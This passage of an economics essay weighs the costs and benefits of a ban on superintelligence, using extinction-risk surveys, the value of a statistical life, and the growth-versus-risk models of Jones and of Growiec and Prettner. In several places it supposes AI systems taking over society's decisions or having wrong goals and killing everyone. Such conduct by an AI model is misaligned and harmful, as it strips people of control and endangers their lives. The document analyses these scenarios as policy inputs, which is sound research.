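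The 8.1% average is only as reliable as the input ranges, which Jones chose himself. When he raised the highest possible risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stresses the huge uncertainty about the inputs but praises Jones for tackling the problem anyway. Jones's formula is most useful for showing which beliefs would justify spending nothing, so readers can decide whether to accept them.

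The economist Justin Wolfers brought similar reasoning to a wider audience in September 2026 with his essay "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?", which applied costs, benefits and utility functions to AI safety. In a follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) addressed whether slowing AI down would mean losing the bet that the American economy has placed on it. He replied that Americans should get more comfortable with losing that bet, arguing that the investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the costs and benefits of very powerful AI run to quadrillions or even quintillions of dollars.

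The figures in the quadrillions can be reproduced by multiplying the 2025 VSL of $14.2 million by 330 million Americans, which gives $4.7 quadrillion. A 1% chance of all of them dying is then an expected loss of $47 trillion. Applying the same VSL to everyone in the world gives a little over $100 quadrillion, or about a tenth of a quintillion. Reaching quintillions requires a further assumption, such as counting future people.

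Wolfers is right that investors' losses are too small to decide the question. But he thinks the stakes are enormous on both sides, because the same technology could bring unprecedented growth and longer, healthier lives. His argument supports slowing down and adding guardrails even if shareholders lose trillions, but it can't show that a permanent ban is worthwhile, because a ban would also give up those gains.

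### Where the probability comes from

Every estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction is someone's judgment, because there are no past cases to count, as there are with road crashes. These judgments differ enormously.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in October 2023. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10% depending on the question, and the mean estimates were above 10%.

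The same group's newest results come from a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. His guess that the numbers would probably be higher today is plausible, given how much AI has advanced since. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that a separate survey found more than half of AI researchers want to slow or stop frontier development. An analyst can't turn that result into a probability, because it is evidence about which policies researchers favor.

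The wording of the questions affects the answers more than it should. In the 2023 survey, the median was 10% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control AI, but 5% when it covered any way that AI could cause the same outcome, even though the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the gap suggests that many of them had no settled number in mind. Forecasts of AI progress also depended on wording. Researchers expected an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't expect an even chance of full automation of every occupation until 2116.

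Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Her team checked for one obvious bias, that worried researchers might be more likely to respond, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about who answered, but it can't show that people who are good at building AI are also good at forecasting its effects decades ahead.

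Specialist forecasters have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on shorter-term questions) put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. But the superforecasters badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. This does not show that the superforecasters also underestimated the danger, but it is a reason to put less trust in the lowest figures.

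Some researchers inside the AI companies are far more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. The philosopher Toby Ord also estimates the existential risk from AI at 10%, but over a century, which would be only about 1% a decade if the risk were spread evenly. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but an analyst would need a number to include that risk in a calculation.

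The economist Dean Baker is suspicious of such warnings from company heads, and in *The Big Whine* (2026) he asks why executives who believe them don't shut their companies down. He acknowledges having very limited expertise in AI, but believes human extinction is far more likely to come from President Trump starting a nuclear war than from AI. Ord considers AI the greater danger, and puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Executives' motives are a good reason to discount what they say, but matter less for the surveys, because most of the 1,580 respondents were, as Alexander points out, academics with no company affiliation.

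An analyst would have to adjust these estimates before using them. The surveys combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, which could be terrible without killing anyone, and the VSL only covers deaths. If half of a 10% risk were disempowerment that killed nobody, the analyst should apply the VSL to the remaining 5% and value the disempowerment some other way.

Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within the century and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. An analyst who uses the 10% should therefore also multiply the gains from AI by the 50% chance that it arrives.

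An analyst also has to choose between the median and the mean. If the analyst finds every respondent equally credible, they should use the mean to calculate an expected value. In the 2023 survey, the mean was at least twice the median for some questions. A few very high estimates can raise the mean a lot, so it matters how credible the people who gave them are.

The example below shows how much the choice of estimate affects the benefits. It assumes that a ban halves the extinction risk, that extinction would otherwise come in ten years, and that the VSL is $11.8 million.

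| Extinction risk without a ban | Where the figure comes from | Value of the ban to Americans at 7% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | $3.8 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| 1% | Jones's baseline | $9.9 trillion | $14.5 trillion |
| 5% | Lower survey median, 2023 | $49 trillion | $72 trillion |
| 10% | Ord's figure for the century | $99 trillion | $145 trillion |

Even the lowest figure is several times the $1 trillion enforcement cost in the earlier example. At a given discount rate, the highest figure is 26 times the lowest, so uncertainty about the probability affects these figures far more than the choice of discount rate does.

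Daniel Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers have money at stake, so their estimates of the harm could be more careful than survey answers. This should help with an AI-caused power failure or pandemic, but much less with extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim and an insurer would lose nothing by setting the price too low.

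Uncertainty about the probability of extinction isn't a reason to treat it as zero. The mathematician Tim Gowers agreed to advise a new AI safety institute even though he did not know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Counting only Americans would reduce that to about 330,000, still far more than most safety rules save. The argument works for research because research costs little, whereas a ban could cost a great deal.

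### Why a case for safety spending is not a case for a ban

The calculations by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones don't subtract the benefits of superintelligence, because the policies they study would still let people build it. Jones explicitly assumes that AI will be developed. In his model, AI may make income grow quickly, and safety spending uses some of that income without slowing its growth. A ban would change that growth. In a separate 2024 paper, Jones considered whether to build AI at all and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces ordinary deaths.

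Wolfers was asked whether safety measures can leave AI working just as well, as airbags do with a car. If they can, their cost is little more than the money spent on them. If they make AI slower or less useful, the analyst has to add the value of what it can no longer do. A ban on superintelligence is the extreme case, since it gives up everything that only superintelligence could do. Shulman and Thornley recognize this kind of cost when they warn that very cautious regulation of technology might deny people living today better goods and cures for diseases.

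The spending models also leave out an advantage of a ban. In Jones's baseline, half of the extinction risk would remain however much people spent on safety, and the only way to remove that half is not to build the technology. If the risk that spending can't remove is large, a country could spend the ideal amount on safety and still face enough danger to justify a ban.

An analyst therefore has to compare the ban with safety spending as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and that eliminating this risk is worth $19.8 trillion to Americans at a 7% discount rate. A safety program that costs $400 billion and removes half of the risk has a net benefit of $9.5 trillion. A fully effective ban removes all of the risk, but it costs $1 trillion to enforce and gives up the gains from superintelligence. The ban is better than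 doing nothing if the present value of those gains is below $18.8 trillion. It is better than the safety program only if their present value is below $9.3 trillion, about a third of one year's US GDP.

The more effective safety work is, the harder it is to justify a ban. Someone who agrees with Miotti that no foreseeable technical method would keep humans in control of superintelligence should expect the safety program to reduce the risk much less. If the program removed only a tenth of the risk at the same cost, the ban would be the better option as long as the gains lost to the ban were worth less than $17.2 trillion.

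## Whether the value of a statistical life can be applied to extinction

Every dollar figure so far for the benefit of a ban comes from multiplying a reduction in the risk of death by the VSL. But the VSL is the rate at which people trade money for tiny changes in risk, and multiplying it by large changes can give sums that people could not pay.

At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 50% risk of death would be worth $5 million to each person, more than most people will ever earn. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) estimates that the average American consumes only about $1.6 million over a lifetime. At $10 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, over 100 times what the US economy produces in a year. This total can't be what Americans are willing to pay, because it is far more than they could pay.

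### What people would pay and what they would accept

A person can pay no more for safety than she has, but there is no limit to the compensation she might demand for accepting danger. The philosopher Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, explains why this compensation rises faster than the risk. Money may be worthless to her if she dies, so as her chance of dying rises, each dollar is worth less to her and she needs more of them. He thinks the sum she would demand for certain death is probably infinite.

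Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, derives a formula for large risks. In its simplest version, the VSL rises in proportion to wealth and money is worth nothing to the dead. The most that a person with wealth W would pay to remove a risk of death p is then

W × [1 − (1 − p)^(V ÷ W)]

where V is her VSL for a tiny risk. The least she would accept to take on the same risk is

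W × [(1 − p)^(−V ÷ W) − 1]

In this example, V is $10 million and W is the $1.6 million that an average American consumes in a lifetime.

| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,970 | $10,040 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $97,400 | $103,700 |
| 10% | $1 million | $772,000 | $1.49 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.58 million | $120 million |
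| 100% | $10 million | $1.6 million | No finite sum |

Simple multiplication is almost exactly right for a 1% risk, but for a 50% risk it gives three times what she would pay. So the objection has little effect on the figures in the previous section, most of which involve small cuts in risk. On the same assumptions, a ban that reduced the risk from 10% to 5% would be worth about $459,000 to each person, 8% less than multiplication gives. The correction is much larger for anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

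That result assumes people can draw on a lifetime's consumption. Hammitt limits them to $60,000, the median yearly income of an American household. On that budget, a person would pay $48,600 to remove a 1% risk of death, about half of what multiplying the VSL by the risk gives. Someone with only a 50% chance of surviving the year would pay the entire $60,000 to raise it to 60%, which is $0.6 million per life saved, although the VSL at that level of danger is nearly $20 million. A country that had to pay for its safety within a few years would be closer to Hammitt's case than to the table, because it couldn't spend future income.

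Hammitt doubts that people would pay $48,600, since households at that income spend only about $54,000 a year. But he also describes a survey in which people imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of a cure and of bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of avoiding bankruptcy. People may be willing to give up nearly everything for a large cut in risk but have little to give.

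In *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2018) fitted an economic model to American survey data and found a similar limit. They estimated a VSL of $8.35 million, but calculated that the average person would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain and immediate death. In the published version (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2021), the figures fell to $4.98 million and $251,000, making the VSL about twenty times the payment.

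An analyst has to choose between the last two columns of the table, and for large risks that choice can decide the result. American agencies normally ask how much people would pay to reduce a risk. A supporter of a ban could argue that nobody has agreed to let AI companies endanger them, so the analyst should instead ask how much compensation people would accept for bearing the risk. The two amounts differ by 6% for a 1% risk, but by a factor of 76 for a 50% risk.

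### Measuring the loss as a share of consumption

Economists who study catastrophes often ask what share of its consumption a society would give up to avoid one, because that share can't exceed 100%. Martin and Pindyck (2020) convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They assume the value of a statistical life is seven times lifetime consumption. If the curvature of utility is 2, a death is as bad as losing 88% of one's consumption. Under the same assumptions, a pandemic that killed 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu, would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. They conclude that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption permanently to avoid major pandemics.

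Setting the share of deaths in Martin and Pindyck's formula to 100% would not give a valid figure for extinction. They justify using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic is a small risk to each individual. They also assume that the wealth of the dead passes to other people, but after extinction no one would be left to inherit it.

Martin and Pindyck's earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), is about facing several threats at once. Suppose two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless someone averts them. With a curvature of 2, people would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either one, but only 60% to avert both, because the first sacrifice leaves them poorer and makes the second more painful. If averting each one costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but people do best by paying for only one.

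Dealing with the worst threat first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, people would give up 50% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe, which would cost 33%, and 37.5% to avert each of two others, which would cost 20% each. If they could avert only one, it should be the first. But if they can avert more than one, the best plan is to avert only the other two.

A ban that cost 1% or 2% of consumption would hardly affect the case for other precautions. If it cost a third of consumption, it would have to compete with defenses against pandemics and nuclear war, and passing its own cost-benefit test wouldn't be enough to justify it. However, the 2015 paper treats every catastrophe as a loss of consumption. When the threats are extinction risks, one precaution can make another more valuable, because there is little benefit in surviving one threat if the other kills everyone.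 If AI and nuclear war each had an independent 50% chance of killing everyone, removing one threat would raise the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other as well would raise it from 50% to 100%.

### Posner's appraisal of a particle collider

In a 2004 book, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, asked whether the government should shut down a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The collider smashed heavy atomic nuclei together, and a few people feared that this could create an exotic form of matter that would consume the planet.

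Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, goes through his calculation. Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion in present value over ten years, and the cost of building and running it at $1.7 billion. He assumed a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 10 million, which is 1 in a million over the decade. To price extinction, he multiplied $50,000 per life by six billion people and doubled the result as a rough allowance for future generations. That made $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. The net benefit was

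$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − ($500 trillion ÷ 1,000,000) = −$100 million

so the collider narrowly failed.

Posner freely admitted that he had made up the $250 million a year. Johnson, a law professor, made up a different number, $350 million, and reduced the value of a life to $35,000. These small changes to two invented inputs turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future generations, but restoring it still leaves a gain of about $950 million.

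Posner's weakest input is his value of $50,000 per life. He knew that wage studies pointed to about $5 million, but supposed that people would pay disproportionately little to avoid a minuscule risk. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad whether it was likely or not, and that Posner built people's irrationality about small risks into his calculation. At $5 million each, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million risk costs $30 billion and the collider fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. Even those who accept Posner's discount for minuscule risks have no reason to apply it to AI, where the risks under discussion are thousands of times larger.

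Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is little help in such cases. He would have judges examine how far to trust the scientists' assurances, for example by asking how new the theory is and whether the experts have a stake in the answer. That would help with AI too, but judges would still need to know how much risk is too much. Posner's figures imply an answer. Leaving extinction aside, the collider was worth $400 million, so it broke even at a risk of 1 in 1.25 million over the decade. With lives at $5 million each, it would have broken even at about 1 in 75 million. The answer depends so heavily on the dollar value put on a life because the collider's benefits were all in money.

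### What governments spend on asteroids

Chevalier's *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones's paper on AI safety spending, compares the VSL with what the United States spends to reduce one extinction risk, asteroid collisions. She puts the yearly chance of a collision fatal to the US, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's program has halved it. Over ten years, that would reduce the risk by 12 in a million and save about 4,100 of 340 million Americans in expectation. The program cost $3 billion at a generous estimate, or about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones.

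Chevalier suggests two explanations for this. The public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case the VSL overstates the benefits of a ban. Or people may care a great deal about extinction but find tiny probabilities hard to judge, so politicians feel little pressure to spend more. A 2023 Pew survey fits the second explanation better, since only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not undertake asteroid defense at all. Chevalier expects the public to find AI risk even harder to judge, because its probability is subjective.

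About 40% of the risk in Chevalier's estimate comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but the calculation treats a hit from one of those as if it killed every American. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million per life, still far below the benchmark. A more serious problem is that a government may be willing to pay more for something than it did, just as a family that buys a $30 smoke detector might gladly have paid $300. The low spending shows a low valuation only if another $3 billion would have removed the rest of the risk and Congress chose not to spend it. Chevalier's assumption of constant returns implies that the extra money would have removed that risk, but she acknowledges that the technology may not work that way.

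Chevalier also points out that countries can free-ride on one another's asteroid defenses. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. She fears the problem would be worse with AI, where a country could respond to American restraint by taking more risks to capture the economic gains. Low spending could therefore reflect each country's reluctance to pay for everyone else's safety, even if all of them would value a binding treaty highly.

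### When extreme outcomes swamp the calculation

The climate economist Weitzman (2009) raised a different problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Under some conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no limit, so cost-benefit analysis cannot give a sensible answer. He called this the dismal theorem.

The theorem concerns fat-tailed risks, whose probability falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. Suppose that each further tenfold fall in consumption is a tenth as likely as the last. If the curvature of utility is 2, each tenfold fall also makes an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable. Each worse outcome therefore adds ten times as much to the expected value of an extra dollar as the one before. The total grows without limit, which seems to imply that society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger slightly. Weitzman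 argued that such tails arise naturally when people have too little experience of a danger to rule out the worst cases, and that their effect can easily outweigh discounting. That description fits superintelligence at least as well as it fits climate change.

Nordhaus (2010) replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including fat tails and strong aversion to risk. Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. If that value has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite even with fat tails, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities.

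Pindyck's objection is convincing for extinction on the present-people view, because the most that can be lost is the rest of the life of everyone now alive, which is enormous but finite. Treating the loss as infinite would not help an analyst either. Johnson shows that if extinction is an infinite loss, a project with "no risk of any significance" has zero expected loss from extinction if the phrase means zero risk, but an infinite expected loss if it means one in a trillion. A ban would also leave some chance of extinction, from illegal AI projects or from other dangers that superintelligence might have prevented. Banning and not banning would then both have an infinite expected loss, and the analyst couldn't compare them.

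Weitzman's broader warning still applies to the probabilities, and it is another reason to use the mean of the credible estimates instead of a single best guess.

### Counting life-years on both sides

The dollar value placed on a life matters most when an analyst compares lives with money, as Posner did. Much of the hoped-for gain from superintelligence is also in years of life, so the analyst can compare it directly with the years at risk.

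The dollar value assigned to a life-year doesn't affect the break-even risk, because it multiplies both the expected loss and the expected gain. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which would take 40 remaining years from the average person, and a 90% chance of extending the average life by 20 years. The expected loss is 4 years and the expected gain is 18. At HHS's $611,000 per life-year, before any discounting, those are worth $2.4 million and $11 million. At $100,000 per life-year, they are worth $400,000 and $1.8 million. The gain is 4.5 times the loss in both cases, so building superintelligence has a net benefit. If the risk were 50%, the expected loss would be 20 years and the expected gain 10, so a ban would have a net benefit at either value.

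Broome's argument supports this approach. He compares willingness to pay for reducing a risk to a measuring rod that keeps changing length, because money is worth less to people closer to death. He argues that the badness of a risk is the probability of the outcome times the outcome's badness, and he suggests measuring the value of a life by the total well-being in its years. He grants that this may miss some of what is bad about extinction, such as any value the human species has beyond the well-being of its members.

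Counting life-years also keeps either side from objecting to the VSL only when it suits them. Twenty extra years of life at $611,000 each come to $12.2 million, which hardly anyone could pay. An opponent of the ban who rejects the VSL for extinction because the sums are unaffordable should reject it for life extension too.

The value of a life-year doesn't cancel out completely, because some effects of a ban are measured in money. The cost of enforcement matters little. The $1 trillion in the earlier example is about $2,900 per American, which is worth less than two days of life at $611,000 per life-year, or eleven days at $100,000. Extra income could matter much more. Suppose the risk of extinction is 40%, so that superintelligence has an expected loss of 16 years of life per person and an expected gain of 12. Suppose also that, if it goes well, it brings each person extra income worth $1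 million. At $611,000 per life-year, that income adds about one year to the expected gain, and the ban still passes the cost-benefit test. At $100,000, it adds six years, and the ban fails.

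## Valuing the economic growth a ban would give up

Some economists think AI could make the economy grow by 10% a year or more, compared with about 2% in the US over the past 150 years. A permanent ban would give up that extra growth. An analyst who simply added up the lost dollars would reach the absurd conclusion that even a 99% chance of extinction was worth accepting. Income growing at 10% a year outpaces even the 7% discount rate, so its present value would have no limit if the growth never stopped.

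The sum is wrong because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to people however rich they become. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) advise against relying on a standard discount rate for projects that may change the economy's growth rate, and recommend an explicit analysis of people's welfare instead. For superintelligence, the result of that analysis depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer.

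### How extra money loses its value

The curvature of utility measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Jones gave the intuition in the slides for a 2025 talk: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV." Suppose a person's spending doubles from $40,000 to $80,000 a year. With a curvature of 1, an extra dollar is then worth half as much to her as before. With a curvature of 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and with 3 an eighth.

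Economists call a curvature of 1 logarithmic utility. Every doubling of spending adds the same amount of well-being, so going from $4 million a year to $8 million helps as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000, and well-being can rise without limit. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. If the first adds one unit of well-being, the second adds half a unit and the third a quarter, and the total never exceeds two units, however many doublings follow. Any curvature above 1 puts a ceiling on well-being, which economists call bounded utility.

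### Lives lost against growth gained

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal the following year, asked how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of extinction. To keep the model simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors enjoy their higher consumption forever. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

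δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the growth. The size of the population and the discount rate affect both sides equally, so they cancel out.

Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, the expected loss of life in the first year of use is worth 6% of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10%, so people should run it. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for additional money, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10, and the curvature of the utility function determines how soon that happens.

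| Curvature | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they should not take the risk at all. In the first year, the expected loss from extinction would be worth 12% of a year's consumption, while the gain from growth would be only 10%. This holds for any curvature of the utility function, because curvature only matters once people have become richer.

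Jones says that he made up both risk rates. There is better evidence for the value of a year of life, and the result depends on it just as much. HHS's figure of $611,000 is about eleven times the $56,000 of yearly consumption per person that Jones used in his later paper on safety spending, which makes v about 11. A 1% yearly risk is then as bad as losing 11% of a year's consumption, so people should not run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. The $100,000 threshold that some health analysts use makes v about 1.8, and people should then start running the AI even at a yearly risk of 5%.

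The model also assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off, which overstates AI's benefits. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds 2% ordinary growth in the years without AI and spreads the danger over time. The best length of time to use AI then falls from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another. If AI brings 30% growth, the change makes little difference.

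### Why infinite wealth would not settle the matter

A permanent ban is closer to the single yes-or-no choice in Jones's second model. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Building AI carries an immediate, one-time risk of killing everyone. If humanity survives, it gets either 10% annual growth or a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, which is the break-even risk for a ban that costs nothing to enforce.

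| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the break-even risk by only about two percentage points. If a year of life at today's American living standards is worth 6 units of well-being, then under Jones's formula a year can be worth at most 7, even with infinite consumption. A six-in-seven chance of getting 7 is worth the same as a certain 6, so the break-even risk for infinite consumption is one in seven, or about 14%.

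Ordinary growth lowers the break-even risk further. With growth of 2% a year, people would approach the same ceiling without AI, but more slowly, and in Jones's calculation this halves the break-even risk from 14% to 7.1%. A higher discount rate would give less weight to that later, safer growth, but no discount rate could raise the break-even risk above 14%.

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists assume a curvature above 1.

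### When AI also lowers death rates

The last two columns of the table show the results if AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The break-even risk then rises above 25%, even with a curvature of 3.

Jones's explanation is that lives saved and lives risked are measured in the same units. Someone who already has plenty of money gains little from more of it, but an extra year of life lets her enjoy everything she has. In the model, discounting at 1% a year and a 1% yearly chance of death leave each person with the equivalent of 50 years ahead. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so people should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for the lower death rate alone. Extra income raises that limit by only a few percentage points.

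The lower British discount rate for health, which HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) retains, rests on the same idea.

Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that the two differ because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. This difference matters less on the present-people view, since each living person loses the same expected years of life either way, although parents may care a great deal about whether their children outlive them.

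Another objection is that Jones lets AI change death rates but not birth rates. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) lets AI double population growth from 1% to 2%. The acceptable risk, about 30% in the original model, rises to 52% if every additional person counts fully, but falls to 8% if each additional person counts less than the one before. An analyst who counts only people now alive can leave births out, and gets Jones's figures if those people discount their own future at 1% a year.

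### A planner who would accept almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. They consider AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. In their main scenarios, this AI takes over society's important decisions, because they expect slow human decision-making would otherwise hold back explosive growth. The AI might have the wrong goals from the start and kill everyone at once, or it might start out well but go wrong later in a way nobody could correct.

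They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 5% to 40% after an AI takeover, and discount well-being at between 0.2% and 5% a year. Their central case has a curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, roughly the historical growth rate of computing power. A planner trying to do the best for humanity would then build the AI only under the following conditions:

- If the danger is immediate extinction, its probability must be below 0.28%.
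- If extinction is certain to come eventually, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If the main danger is an AI that goes wrong after 50 years, the probability of that must be below 1.2%.
- If the yearly risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner should never build it.

With a curvature of 2, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is about 1 in 87,000. With logarithmic utility it is 45%.

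That range is much wider than Jones's, mainly because of the value the paper implicitly puts on a year of life. Jones chose his formula to match evidence that a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set the value of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their published thresholds correspond to people now consuming about 47,000 times that level, which is the ratio if consumption is measured in dollars and subsistence is one dollar a year. With a curvature of 1.5, that ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, or $20 million.

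No government uses a figure close to that. If a year of life is worth 11 years' consumption, as HHS's value suggests, the same growth, discount rate and curvature give a break-even risk of about 10% instead of 0.28%. With Jones's value of 6, it is about 16%. Supporters of a ban therefore should not cite the 0.28% as the result of standard cost-benefit analysis. The 45% in the logarithmic case is easier to defend in this respect, because the paper's assumptions in that case make a year of life worth about 11 years' consumption.

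The result also depends on the assumption about takeover. If people could get rapid growth while keeping control of important decisions, a ban would give up that growth without preventing a takeover.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to make the AI safe. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30% a year, losing seven-eighths of consumption sets people back by about seven years. Like Jones's figures for safety spending, this result supports paying for safer AI but doesn't measure what a ban would be worth.

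Two other papers question these models. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people. An analyst can address this by counting only the probability that it actually kills them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. If people lost their sense of purpose in a fully automated economy, for example, these models would overstate what a ban gives up.

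### The curvature governments use

Jones's strict results depend on a curvature of 2 or 3, but governments generally use lower figures. HM Treasury uses 1.0 in its discount rate, although it also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. It uses 1.3 to give more weight to benefits for poorer people. Freeman and Groom think the plausible range is 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25 for both purposes. The 2023 US Circular, now revoked, suggested 1.4 for weighting benefits by income. Under the 2003 Circular, analysts add up dollars without such weights.

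The following break-even risks come from putting official and recommended curvatures into the formula for Jones's second model, assuming 10% growth and no change in death rates. Jones reports only the 4.9% in the last row.

| Curvature | Source | Year of life worth 6 years' consumption | Year of life worth 11 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UK discount rate | 36% | 25% |
| 1.25 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 17% | 11% |
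| 1.4 | US 2023 Circular (revoked) | 12% | 8% |
| 1.5 | Top of Freeman and Groom's range | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | Jones | 4.9% | 2.8% |

At the recommended British curvature of 1.25, growth alone would outweigh a 10% risk of extinction (the higher of the two survey medians), though only narrowly if a year of life is worth 11 years' consumption. At a curvature of 2, even a 5% risk, the lower median, would justify a ban before enforcement costs are counted. So the claim that growth can't justify much extinction risk is true for the curvatures Jones emphasizes, but not for the ones governments use.

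HHS's assumption that the VSL rises in proportion to income also suggests a low curvature. In Jones's model, doubling consumption multiplies the dollar value of a year of life by about 2.2 if the curvature is 1, and by 4.3 if it is 2. Anyone who uses a curvature of 2 in an American appraisal would need to explain why the value of life would rise so much faster with income than HHS assumes.

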